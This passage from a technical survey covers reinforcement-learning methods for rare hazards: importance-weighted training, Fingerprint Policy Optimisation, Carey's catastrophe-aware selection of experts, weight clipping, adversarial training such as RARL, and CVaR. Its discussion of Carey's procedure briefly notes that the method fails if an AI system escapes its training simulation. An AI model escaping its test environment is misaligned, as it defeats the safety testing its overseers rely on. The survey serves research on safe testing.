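Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove a general version of this result. Their weights correct for a change of policy rather than a change of environment, but are also products of one ratio per step. Under mild conditions, an episode's weight shrinks toward zero as the episode gets longer, while the variance of the weighted return grows exponentially. The estimate remains correct on average only because a few very rare episodes have very large weights.

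The designer can avoid much of the loss in effective sample size by choosing a lower training frequency for the hazard. At q = 0.01 per step, 63% of 100-step episodes still include at least one hazard, but the effective sample size of a million episodes is about 440,000. As a rough rule, when the hazard is much rarer in deployment than in training, the effective sample size falls by a factor of e for each extra hazard expected per training episode, so ten per episode is too many.

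Another option is to use fewer ratios. A reward at step 5 can't depend on what happens at step 50, so its weight needs only the first five ratios. A designer can also weight each state by how often it occurs in deployment compared with training, which avoids multiplying ratios. Liu and colleagues show that if the ratios are bounded and known, variance then grows with the square of the episode length instead of exponentially. In short episodes, however, either change can increase variance. In one of their two-step examples, the variance is 0.23 with whole-episode weights, 0.27 with weights for each reward and 0.32 with weights for each state. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which deals with rare delays in queues, also notes that weighting states instead of whole episodes can greatly reduce variance. Capping the largest weights reduces variance too, but introduces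 bias.

Elvira and colleagues object that the approximate formula does not depend on the quantity the designer wants to estimate. If training uses the true frequency, every weight is 1 and the formula gives a full effective sample size, even if no hazard has ever occurred. The formula can also understate how useful the episodes are. In the mountain car at a training frequency of 0.8, it gives an effective sample size of only 20% of the actual number of episodes, yet OFFER learned far more from them than the baseline did from unweighted ones. Resampling the episodes in proportion to their weights also restores a full effective sample size, because the copies all count equally, even if they are all copies of one episode. The formula is a useful warning when weights vary wildly over long episodes, but a poor guide to how often to sample a hazard.

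### Fingerprint Policy Optimisation

Whiteson later worked on a method that leaves the weights out. In *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019) train the policy on altered experience as if it were real, but choose the training distribution by its effect on the true expected return. They criticise OFFER because the policy may not learn most from the proposal with the least gradient variance, and because the weights require a full model of the simulator's transitions and can become unstable when a setting affects more than the starting state. The designer can partly address the problems with the weights if the simulator draws a setting once per episode and records it. The weight is then the setting's true probability divided by its training probability, because the transitions cancel. The instability remains if the simulator draws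 the setting afresh at every step.

Each round of Fingerprint Policy Optimisation (FPO) works as follows:

1. FPO picks a training distribution for the simulator settings.
2. The current policy runs in settings from that distribution, and an ordinary policy-gradient method updates it without any correction.
3. FPO runs the new policy in each possible setting and averages the returns using the true probabilities. For continuous settings, it uses numerical integration.
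4. FPO adds the result to a statistical model that predicts the true return after an update from the policy and the training distribution. The model guides the next choice.

This procedure is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which favours choices that the model predicts will do well and choices whose results are still uncertain. A neural network with thousands of parameters is too large an input for such a model, so FPO describes each policy by a "fingerprint" that combines the training round with a simple summary of either the states the policy visits or the actions it takes.

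FPO therefore uses the event's true frequency to evaluate the policy but not to update it. If oversampling made the policy too cautious, its true return would fall and FPO would learn to choose a different distribution. But FPO looks only one update ahead, and Paul and colleagues support it with experiments, not a proof of convergence.

The tests used three tasks, with ten random starts each. In the first, an agent earned more the closer it walked to a cliff edge, but lost 5,000 if it fell. The edge's position varied, and the agent couldn't see it. In the second, a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah had a target speed of 2 in 98% of cases. In the other 2%, the target was 4, with a large bonus. In the third, a four-legged robot called the ant had a 5% chance of damage at speeds above 2, and damage carried a large penalty. The table gives the median true expected return of the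 final policies.

| Method | Training distribution | Cliff | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | Chosen each round, uncorrected | 442 | 5,464 | 674 |
| Random | Random each round, uncorrected | 359 | 2,133 | 576 |
| Enum | Every setting, weighted by true probability | – | 2,796 | 273 |
| OFFER | Chosen to reduce gradient variance, corrected | – | 1,097 | – |
| Naïve | True frequency | −136 | 1,071 | −1,669 |

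The FPO row uses the state fingerprint and the simpler of two rules for choosing the next distribution. With the other rule, the half-cheetah's median was only 3,187, so FPO's large lead over Enum depends partly on the choice of rule.

OFFER did little better than the naïve method on the half-cheetah. With both methods, the robot learned to run at a speed of about 2 and didn't pursue the bonus. This is compatible with OFFER's convergence result, which allows it to stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. Enum optimises exactly the right objective and always includes the rare setting, but it still did worse than FPO on both robots and worse than random, uncorrected training on the ant, so a correct objective doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. On the half-cheetah, FPO trained with the higher target in about 60% of cases, which probably gave the robot enough practice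 at high speeds to learn that the bonus was worth pursuing.

These tasks favour uncorrected training, however. On the ant, Paul and colleagues also tried fixed damage probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. Agents trained at these probabilities all eventually matched FPO, although they learned more slowly at first. At the true probability of 5%, the penalty was already large enough to make staying below a speed of 2 the better choice, so raising the probability couldn't make the ant too cautious about its speed. Similarly, on the half-cheetah, policies that pursued the bonus earned far more at its true frequency than those that ignored it. An icy road where driving fast is only slightly better than driving slowly would be a harder test.

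*Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (2024) continues the research on choosing what to sample and includes a convergence analysis. FPO's way of avoiding weights relies on checking the true return, which is easy when a single setting has two possible values. But a hazard that can occur independently at each of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, too many to run one by one. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that numerical integration may not scale to many settings either.

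## Choosing an expert when some cause rare catastrophes

A designer may need to choose among several finished policies, knowing that some could cause a disaster on rare inputs. Ryan Carey (2016), in *Online Learning 2*, treats this choice as a bandit problem and describes a form of corrected training for it. He credits the idea to Jessica Taylor. The post was published on 29 October 2016 and is now on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

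### Testing first, deploying later

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only the chosen arm's result. In Carey's version, the arms are K experts, each with a fixed way of responding to inputs. Catastrophes do no harm during an exploration phase, because they happen in simulation or because human overseers only evaluate the responses. The learner then deploys one expert.

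On input x, expert i earns a reward R(x, i) between 0 and b and carries a catastrophic risk C(x, i) between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ

where τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is 0.0001 and b is 1, a certain catastrophe cancels the highest possible reward from 10,000 inputs. The learner succeeds if the average payoff of its chosen expert in deployment is within ε of the best expert's, and it should succeed with probability at least 1 − δ.

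Inputs in deployment follow a distribution p. If the learner also draws its test inputs from p, payoffs can fall anywhere between −1/τ and b. Median Elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, then needs a number of tests proportional to

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

The squared range makes this number enormous, because a penalty of 10,000 that almost never occurs can still decide which expert is best.

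### A cap on the penalty

Taylor's idea is to look for catastrophes where they are likely. Let qᵢ be the distribution of inputs on which expert i causes catastrophes:

qᵢ(x) = p(x) × C(x, i) / (average risk of expert i in deployment)

The learner doesn't know qᵢ but has a guess, q̂ᵢ, which serves as the proposal distribution. Each test can then use two inputs. The learner draws x from p to measure the reward and x′ from q̂ᵢ to measure the risk. It multiplies the penalty by the likelihood ratio p(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′) and caps the result, which gives the surrogate payoff

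Sᵢ = R(x, i) − min{ a(ε + b), [p(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′)] × C(x′, i)/τ }

The factor a describes the quality of the guess. Carey assumes that q̂ᵢ gives every input at least 1/a of the probability that qᵢ gives it. The number of tests is now proportional to

K × (b + a(ε + b))² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

With a maximum reward of 1, a risk tolerance of 0.0001, a regret tolerance ε of 0.1 and a guess-quality factor of 10, the cap is 11, and the squared range falls from 10,001², or about 100 million, to 12² = 144. For ten experts and a 5% chance of failure, the formulas give about 430,000 tests instead of 300 billion, before multiplying by constants that Carey doesn't specify. A more severe catastrophe doesn't require more tests, because τ no longer appears in the formula.

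The speed-up in this example is roughly a factor of 700,000, because the bounds depend on the squares of the ranges. Carey instead puts the speed-up at the ratio of the cap to the original range, which would be a factor of about 900.

### Why the cap doesn't affect good experts

Carey proves that capping the penalty for a catastrophe changes the value only of experts that would lose anyway, so the cap does not defeat the purpose of testing for catastrophes.

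Let Lᵢ be expert i's average penalty in deployment, which is its average risk divided by τ. Substituting the definition of qᵢ into the weighted penalty gives

[qᵢ(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′)] × Lᵢ

The ratio in brackets is at most a, so the weighted penalty is at most aLᵢ. The cap is a(ε + b), so it has no effect unless Lᵢ is greater than ε + b.

If Lᵢ is that large, the cap may reduce some penalties, but their average stays at or above ε + b, because the guess selects each catastrophic input at least 1/a times as often as qᵢ would and a capped penalty equals a(ε + b). The expert's reward is at most b, so its average score is at most −ε. An expert that never causes a catastrophe scores at least 0. Any expert affected by the cap therefore scores at least ε below the best, so any expert closer to the best score than that has its exact value.

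In the numerical example, an expert with a 1 in 20,000 risk has an average penalty of 0.5. Its weighted penalties never exceed 5, so the cap of 11 doesn't change them. An expert with a 1 in 1,000 risk has an average penalty of 10, and some of its weighted penalties may reach 100. The cap cuts these to 11, so the expert may score as high as −0.1 when its true value is at most −9. Despite this large error, the expert still scores below a safe one.

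### What happens when the assumptions fail

The proof requires an expert that is safe on every input. Often an expert that does nothing would qualify, but the follow-up post, *Online Learning 3*, points out that a self-driving car can't avoid catastrophes by doing nothing.

If no expert is safe, the cap can reverse the experts' ranking. Suppose two experts both earn the maximum reward of 1, with average penalties of 5 and 3. If the guess gives the first expert's only catastrophic input a probability of 0.1, the weighted penalty is 50. The cap cuts it to 11, so that expert's average penalty falls from 5 to 1.1. If the guess for the second expert is perfect, its average stays at 3. The first expert then ranks higher, with a score of −0.1 against −2, although its true value is −4 and the second's is −2. The learner would still have a warning, because the best score would be below zero, which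 is impossible if one of the experts is safe.

Carey also assumes that the learner knows p, which he acknowledges could be difficult. The learner can measure rewards just by drawing inputs from p, but to calculate a weight it needs the probability of a particular input. A simulator with a few recorded settings can supply that probability, but nobody knows it for a particular camera image. Any error in p(x′) changes the weighted penalty proportionally.

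The assumption about the guess is the most demanding. A uniform guess over n possible inputs always satisfies it with a = n, but that helps only when n is small. In the example, once a exceeds about 9,000, the cap is higher than the original penalty of 10,000 and the new bound is no better than the old one.

A designer who underestimates *a* gets no warning. Suppose an expert earns the maximum reward but causes a catastrophe on one input that makes up 1% of deployment. Its true value is 1 − 100 = −99. If the guess gives that input a probability of 0.001, the learner would need *a* = 1,000. With the cap set for *a* = 10, the average penalty is 0.001 × 11 = 0.011, so the expert scores 0.989 and would beat a safe expert that earned 0.9.

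Without the cap, the expert's score would still average −99, and the poor guess would only make the estimate noisier. With the cap, too few tests could also bias the estimate. Yang and colleagues warn that a learner can't use the weights it has observed to confirm that its proposal covers failures it hasn't observed. They also find that false alarms do less harm than omissions. A guess that includes harmless inputs wastes tests, while one that leaves out dangerous inputs produces very large weights.

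Omissions are a realistic worry. According to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022), searches for failures may settle on a single type, but estimating the overall risk often requires a proposal distribution that covers several.

A guess can be learned from less reliable agents. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict failures using data from earlier in an agent's training, when it failed more often. Across five simulated humanoids, ordinary testing took about 110,000 episodes to find a fall in the median case. Using the network to choose starting positions reduced this to 33. They also used importance sampling to estimate failure rates and to select the most reliable agent from a set, which is close to Carey's problem. Their estimator has no cap, so poor predictions make it less efficient but not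 wrong on average, as long as no predicted risk is zero. The method relies on the final agent failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed, so it could miss a new kind of failure.

The exploration phase must also be harmless. Carey notes that his procedure would fail if an AI system could escape its training simulation. *Online Learning 3* drops the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the inputs. At each step the learner picks an arm and then decides at random whether to test it safely or deploy it. If an arm's penalty exceeds the cap, the learner always tests it, so the cap can't hide that risk in deployment. Over T steps, the number of safe tests grows in proportion to T^(5/6), whatever the value of τ. But the learner needs rough estimates of how often to check each arm, and these must never be too low.

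More recent papers remove the free tests. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), the learner can instead ask a mentor a limited number of questions. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), the learner has no mentor but can abstain from risky decisions.

### Would simpler testing do?

A commenter on Carey's post, apparently the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, questioned whether the procedure improved on testing each expert repeatedly and checking for catastrophes. He pointed out that Carey's bound grows with the square of *a*, although a linear bound seemed possible, and suggested using the simplest algorithm with the right behaviour.

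Taylor appears to have replied that the square is almost certainly unnecessary and that a more careful analysis could probably remove it. According to the same reply, however, testing on ordinary inputs would take a number of tests that depends on 1/τ, and the main purpose of the idea was to avoid this dependence. The commenter explained that he had meant repeated tests on inputs from the guess, q̂ᵢ. They agreed that the remaining difference was that Carey's learner aims to trade reward against risk, while simple testing looks for an expert with no risk.

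Simple testing needs very few tests if the guess is good. Under Carey's assumption, inputs that can lead an expert to a catastrophe have a total probability of at least 1/a under the guess. With a = 10, each test has at least a 10% chance of exposing a dangerous expert, so running 51 tests on each of ten experts would have at least a 95% chance of catching every dangerous one. The learner could then compare the remaining experts' ordinary rewards, which have a range of only 1.

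This screening uses no likelihood ratios, so it doesn't require the probability of any input. This uncorrected oversampling is appropriate when no risk is acceptable, because the true frequency of a catastrophe then doesn't affect the decision. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event too bad to allow even once. But screening rejects an expert with a one-in-a-billion risk as readily as one with a 1% risk. With τ = 0.0001, the one-in-a-billion risk lowers the average reward per input by only 0.00001, and rejecting the expert could sacrifice far more reward than that. A learner needs the correction to weigh the risk against the lost reward.

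### Clipping the likelihood ratio

Carey's cap resembles the more common technique of limiting the likelihood ratio itself. *Distilling Importance Sampling for Likelihood Free Inference* (2019) describes the standard version, truncated importance sampling, which replaces each weight w with min(w, U) for some threshold U. Without the threshold, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate, especially over long episodes, where weights multiply. But *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) notes that after clipping the weights this way, the identity that makes importance sampling exact no longer holds.

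In *Double Clipping*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) prove that this bias always makes the estimate too low when payoffs can't be negative, because each clipped outcome keeps only a fraction U/w of its proper contribution. In the recommendation systems they study, a low estimate makes a new policy look worse than it is, but when the outcomes are losses, it makes a policy look safer.

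Clipping can make the driver from the first section less cautious than it should be. Suppose ice occurs on 3 drives in 1,000, so that going slowly is best. The designer has concentrated the simulator on fog, so ice appears in only 1 training drive in 10,000 and an icy drive needs a weight of 30. With full weights, going fast is worth 6.97 and going slowly 8. If the designer clips the weights at 10 and this affects only icy drives, the values become about 8.97 and 7.98. The driver learns to go fast because clipping has removed two-thirds of the loss from ice. In general, a clipped hazard counts as if its frequency were qU, where q is its training frequency and U is the clipping limit. Here qU is 0.001, a third of the true frequency.

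Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, identify the same danger in deciding whether to deploy a policy trained in simulation. They estimate its safety costs from real data collected by an existing policy, so their ratios compare the two policies' actions rather than hazard frequencies. They call the downward bias from clipping "the only anticonservative direction" in their statistic. For a single decision, they show that clipping understates the expected cost by at most

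(maximum cost) × (1 − average clipped weight)

Clipping lowers the fast driver's average weight from 1 to 0.998. The driver's cost is 1,010 higher on ice than on a dry road, so the bound is 1,010 × 0.002 = 2.02, exactly the cost that clipping removes. A shortfall of 0.002 would be easy to miss when the weights are noisy, but it is enough to reverse the driver's decision.

Clipping has the opposite effect when the designer has oversampled the hazard. At a true frequency of 0.001 and a training frequency of 0.9, an icy drive has a weight of 0.0011 and a dry one 9.99. A threshold of 5 doesn't change the weight of the icy drives but cuts the weight of the dry ones by about half. Going fast then scores 4.000 and going slowly 4.008, so the driver slows down when it should go fast.

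A lower limit on the weights can also cause excess caution. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses weights clipped to between 1 − c and 1 + c, where c = 0 removes the correction. Proximal Policy Optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, applies a similar limit to the ratios between new and old policies, usually with c between 0.1 and 0.2. If a designer used c = 0.2 for the driver's hazard weights at q = 0.1, the weight of an icy drive would rise from 0.01 to 0.8. Going fast would then appear to be worth about −70, close to the −91 with no correction. Lichtenberg and colleagues use a lower limit to offset the bias from the upper one. This reduced the total error in their synthetic tests, but they have no method for choosing the two limits.

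A designer can also prevent large weights without clipping by drawing some training experience from the true distribution, a technique called defensive importance sampling. If half the drives come from the true distribution, no weight can exceed 2, and the estimate stays correct on average. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (2022) cautions that the technique doesn't limit the product of many such weights. The designer also still needs a good guess in Carey's problem, because a catastrophe that the guess missed would turn up only half as often as in ordinary testing, and even with a weight of at most 2, its weighted penalty could reach 20,000.

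## Simulated robots trained against an adversary

The corrected methods described so far need the true frequency of the hazard. A designer who trains a walking robot in simulation may not know it, because the hazards will come from unknown errors in the simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) presents a method, RARL, that trains the robot against a second agent that learns to make it fail. RARL is a form of uncorrected training, because the robot learns from the disrupted episodes without adjusting for how often such disruptions would really occur.

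### A game between two agents

Pinto and his co-authors call the robot's controller the protagonist and its opponent the adversary. At every step, both observe the state and act. The protagonist moves the robot's joints, and the adversary pushes on chosen points of its body. Whatever reward the protagonist receives, the adversary receives the same amount with the sign reversed, so the game is zero-sum. The protagonist wants the policy μ that does best against the most damaging adversary policy ν:

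max_μ min_ν R(μ, ν)

where R is the protagonist's expected total reward.

Solving this game exactly would take too much computation, so RARL trains the protagonist for several updates with the adversary held fixed, then trains the adversary with the protagonist held fixed, and keeps alternating. The adversary has to keep learning because, if it never changed, the protagonist could learn to counter its particular behavior and little else.

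The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. With a force limit of zero, RARL is the same as ordinary training. A higher limit exposes the protagonist to worse episodes, but a very high limit makes learning unstable, and an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from doing the task. The force limit controls how adverse training is, much as q does for an oversampled hazard.

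The adversary can find disturbances that a designer might overlook. In one task, a cart has to balance a pole. When the cart is moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart must speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would do less harm, because the cart could slow down.

### Why RARL has no correction

Pinto and colleagues treat modelling errors, the differences between the simulator and the real world, as extra forces on the robot. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force at the points of contact that opposes the robot's motion. The alternative is to list everything that might differ, such as mass and friction, and train on many combinations, but they consider a complete list infeasible. They hypothesize that a robot that can withstand the adversary's pushes will also cope with errors that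 nobody listed.

The protagonist's training isn't corrected back to ordinary conditions with a likelihood ratio. To calculate one, the designer would need to know how often each push, or an error that acts like it, will occur in deployment. The designer can't get these frequencies from the unmodified simulator, because its accuracy is in doubt and the adversary's forces never occur in it. Correcting toward that simulator would give every disturbed episode a weight of zero and discard what the adversary had contributed.

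Pinto and colleagues aim for a high CVaR rather than a high average reward, and use the adversary to find the bad episodes. Averaging over possible conditions assumes that their distribution is known, and they expect many policies trained on such an average to fail in a different environment.

### When uncorrected training maximises CVaR

The driver from the first section shows how uncorrected training can be a risk-averse objective. With ice at a true frequency of p = 0.001 and a training frequency of q = 0.1, take α = p/q = 0.01. The worst 1% of fast drives contains every icy drive, which is 0.1% of the total, and fills the remaining 0.9% with dry ones. Ice therefore makes up a tenth of this group, and the average is

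0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 10 = −91.

This is exactly the value that uncorrected training gives to going fast. Going slowly earns 8 on every drive, so its CVaR is also 8. The uncorrected driver behaves like one that meets ice at its true frequency but maximizes its average return over only the worst 1% of drives.

A result in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) explains the match. CVaR at level α is the worst average that an opponent could produce by changing outcome probabilities, as long as no probability grows by a factor of more than 1/α. Oversampling multiplies the hazard's probability by q/p and shrinks the rest, so it is one of the changes allowed at α = p/q. The uncorrected value therefore can't be lower than the CVaR at that level. The two are equal when hazard episodes are the policy's worst and all its other episodes have the same payoff.

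If half the dry drives earned 5 and half earned 15, the uncorrected value of going fast would still be −91. But the only dry drives in the worst 1% would be those that earned 5, so the CVaR would be −95.5. The two values differ much more if the hazard is an opportunity, like the towing bonus in the first section. If a driver earned 1,000 on ice and 10 otherwise, the uncorrected value would be 109 and the CVaR 10.

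A designer can also use CVaR to judge the training frequency. Going fast is the better choice only when α is above about 0.505, so even a driver who cares about the worst half of its drives should go slowly. A training frequency of 0.1 corresponds to caring about the worst 1% of drives, and one of 0.5 to caring about the worst 0.2%. A designer who wants a particular α can set q = p/α, but this requires a value for p, as a likelihood ratio does.

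In episodes with many steps, the opponent's total changes need a limit. Chow and colleagues let it change the probabilities at every step, but the product of its changes along any episode can't exceed a budget η. They prove that the worst average it can produce is the CVaR at α = 1/η. With η = 100, the opponent could make one event 100 times as likely or two events each ten times as likely. Oversampling at every step quickly exceeds such a budget. In the earlier example of a hazard that could occur at each of 100 steps, an episode with ten hazards was about 10¹⁶ times as common in training as in deployment. Using an α small enough to permit this would be practically the same as planning for the worst case.

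*ACReL* (Godbout et al., 2021) trains an adversary under this kind of budget. If both players reach the game's equilibrium, the protagonist's policy has the highest possible CVaR at α = 1/η. If they come within ε of equilibrium, its CVaR is within ε of that maximum. These guarantees require access to the simulator's transition probabilities, and the adversary may only change the probabilities of outcomes that were already possible.

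RARL gives no exact α. Its adversary adds forces whose probability in deployment is unknown, so the limit on those forces can't be converted into a limit on how much probabilities may change. Pinto and colleagues say that a stronger adversary makes RARL optimise for lower percentiles, but this doesn't establish which percentile corresponds to a given force limit. The adversary may also fail to find the worst disturbances within its limit.

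Even an exact α can make an agent needlessly cautious. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives an example with α = 0.1 and a 10% chance of a bad transition. The opponent makes that transition certain, so the CVaR doesn't depend on what the agent does after a good transition. Chow and colleagues' method still guards against the worst possible outcome after a good transition, although the agent could maximise its average reward there without lowering its CVaR.

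### Results on five tasks

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each task, they trained 50 policies from different random starts with RARL and with ordinary training. Both methods used the same policy-gradient algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each, tested without any disturbance.

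| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | Centre of the pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better on the half-cheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, but about 1% worse on the other two robots. The researchers report that RARL's average across all the policies was better on all four robots. The pendulum was easy enough for both methods.

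These results are evidence against the claim that uncorrected training always lowers ordinary performance. In theory, adding disturbances can't improve a policy that is already optimal without them. But ordinary training often stops short of the optimum, and according to Pinto and colleagues, only a small fraction of runs on tasks like Walker2d produce a stable walk. The adversary may help by forcing the robot to find a steadier way of moving, which would explain why the advantage is more consistent for the average policy than for the best one.

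The researchers next trained a new adversary against each finished policy. RARL's policies performed better, which is unsurprising because they had been trained against similar adversaries. Changes in mass and friction were a more independent test, since both had stayed at their standard values during training. RARL's policies did better on the tasks where these changes mattered, and for most combinations of mass and friction on the hopper and half-cheetah. This supports the idea that forces can stand in for some modelling errors.

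None of these tasks has a hazard with a known true frequency, so the experiments can't show how much caution would have been justified. Good results without disturbances also don't rule out excess caution in other tasks, since a steadier gait may not reduce a robot's reward, but driving slowly reduces reward on every dry road.

### When the adversary makes training worse

A study of vehicle control found much less benefit. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could disturb its acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. They saw three problems with the zero-sum game:

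- The car became too conservative and performed poorly.
- It failed early in training and never recovered.
- The adversary almost always used the largest disturbance, so the car learned to handle that and coped badly with others.

Ma and colleagues addressed this by giving the adversary a bonus for keeping its disturbances below the maximum strength. Early in training, even a weak disturbance defeats the car, so the adversary does best to use one and keep the bonus. As the car improves, the adversary gains more from stronger disturbances than it loses in bonus. Ma and colleagues also tried neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the opponent's latest policy.

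Only the combination worked well. The car trained with it had no collisions under heavy-tailed disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. With slower steering or a different axle distance, it was safer than a car trained without an adversary and only slightly less efficient. RARL, with or without the bonus, and self-play in the zero-sum game did poorly on both safety and efficiency.

Ma and colleagues suggest that this result arose because the adversary became too strong for the car to recover from, so training settled on a bad policy. Excess caution alone can't explain the result, because an overcautious car should at least crash less. Having less practice may also have hurt the RARL car. In the published settings, it learned from 8 million further samples after a shared starting point, compared with about 40 million for the car without an adversary. But the successful combination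 appears to have had the same number of samples as RARL, so a lack of practice can't be the whole explanation.

Another weakness is that a robot trained against a single adversary may adapt too narrowly to it. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east in a crosswind. If the adversary always sends the wind from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and may fall when the wind stops or changes direction. They therefore trained against several adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode.

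The researchers tested each agent against adversaries from other training runs to check for overfitting. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while agents trained with three did well against both their own and the others. The researchers then changed the friction of different body parts in ways the agents hadn't encountered in training. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

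| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a single adversary helped on these tests, but on a separate set with changed mass and friction, it made the hopper perform 7% worse than training with no adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that Pinto's team had better results because it chose by hand where the adversary could push. In Vinitsky's study, the adversary could only add to the robot's own actions.

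The last row shows the method RARL was meant to replace, in which the designer picks ranges for mass and friction and samples from them evenly. It did best on two robots and worst on the half-cheetah, where the agent learned to run well at low friction but did worse at other friction levels. Changing the friction range fixed the problem. Random sampling is also uncorrected if the ranges don't reflect deployment, and the half-cheetah result shows that the resulting errors don't always make an agent too cautious.

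An adversary can also make the agent train on conditions that will never occur. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helicopter controller whose adversary can choose physically impossible settings. Improving the controller's performance in the worst of these settings makes it fly less well in real conditions. Dong, Hsu and colleagues address this over-pessimism by training a group of adversaries and maximising the agent's average reward against the k adversaries that lower its reward most.

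This average resembles a CVaR, but it is taken over a set of trained adversaries rather than over conditions weighted by how often they occur. It helps only while the adversaries differ, because if each one found the most damaging policy available, the average of the worst k would equal the worst case. The method also doesn't identify which adversaries are unrealistic, so all k could be unrealistic.

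The worst-k agent still did well in tests. On the hopper without disturbances, it scored 0.95, compared with 0.78 for ordinary training and 0.79 for RARL, with rewards scaled so that higher is better. Against an adversary newly trained to defeat it, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.42 and 0.54. On the half-cheetah, it also scored higher than the other two in both tests. On Walker2d, it matched the others without disturbances and did about twice as well against a new adversary, although the results varied widely between runs.

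The same experiments weaken the earlier evidence that RARL improves ordinary performance. Without disturbances, RARL did slightly better than ordinary training on the hopper (0.79 against 0.78) but worse on the half-cheetah (0.72 against 0.77) and Walker2d (0.84 against 0.85). The gain Pinto and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on the details of training. The worst-k results show that a robust agent can still do well in ordinary conditions.

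More recent methods vary the adversary's strength. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, find that adversarial training tends to settle on robust policies with lower returns, and that varying the adversary's strength reduces this tradeoff. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the strength to how critical each state is, so that the task remains solvable. At intermediate settings, this preserved ordinary performance and outperformed fixed-strength attacks.

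### Estimating the worst case from ordinary experience

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, use importance sampling in the opposite direction from the earlier corrections. Their method, Advis, trains an agent on ordinary episodes and uses weights to estimate how the agent would perform under attack. It deals with attacks on what the agent observes, such as small errors in its sensor readings. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, distinguish such attacks from changes to the environment's dynamics, which include RARL's forces.

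Advis works as follows:

1. The agent collects ordinary episodes.
2. For each observation, Advis calculates how far any permitted error could shift the policy's output.
3. Within those bounds, it gives each action that turned out better than expected the lowest possible probability, and each other action the highest.
4. It divides these worst-case probabilities by the ordinary ones and multiplies the ratios along the episode. The resulting weights turn ordinary returns into an estimate of the return under attack.
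5. The agent learns from its ordinary reward plus a term that encourages a good result under attack.

The worst-case probabilities in step 3 needn't add up to 1, so the estimate is an approximation, not the exact return under any particular attack. The weights also multiply over long episodes, as they did for OFFER, which makes the estimate noisy. Andam and colleagues limit this noise by increasing the permitted error gradually, using short stretches of each episode, and choosing estimators with less variance, some of which are slightly biased.

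Unlike RARL, Advis leaves ordinary experience at its normal frequency and encourages caution through a separate term, whose weight the designer can set. It also needs no second agent. With similar batch sizes, Advis trained in a little over a third of the time taken by PA-ATLA, which alternates between training the agent and the adversary, as RARL does.

The researchers tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. The table gives the ordinary reward and the reward against the most damaging attacker. SA-Reg, the third method, penalises the policy for changing its actions when its observations change slightly.

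| Method | Half-cheetah, ordinary | Half-cheetah, attacked | Hopper, ordinary | Hopper, attacked | Walker2d, ordinary | Walker2d, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

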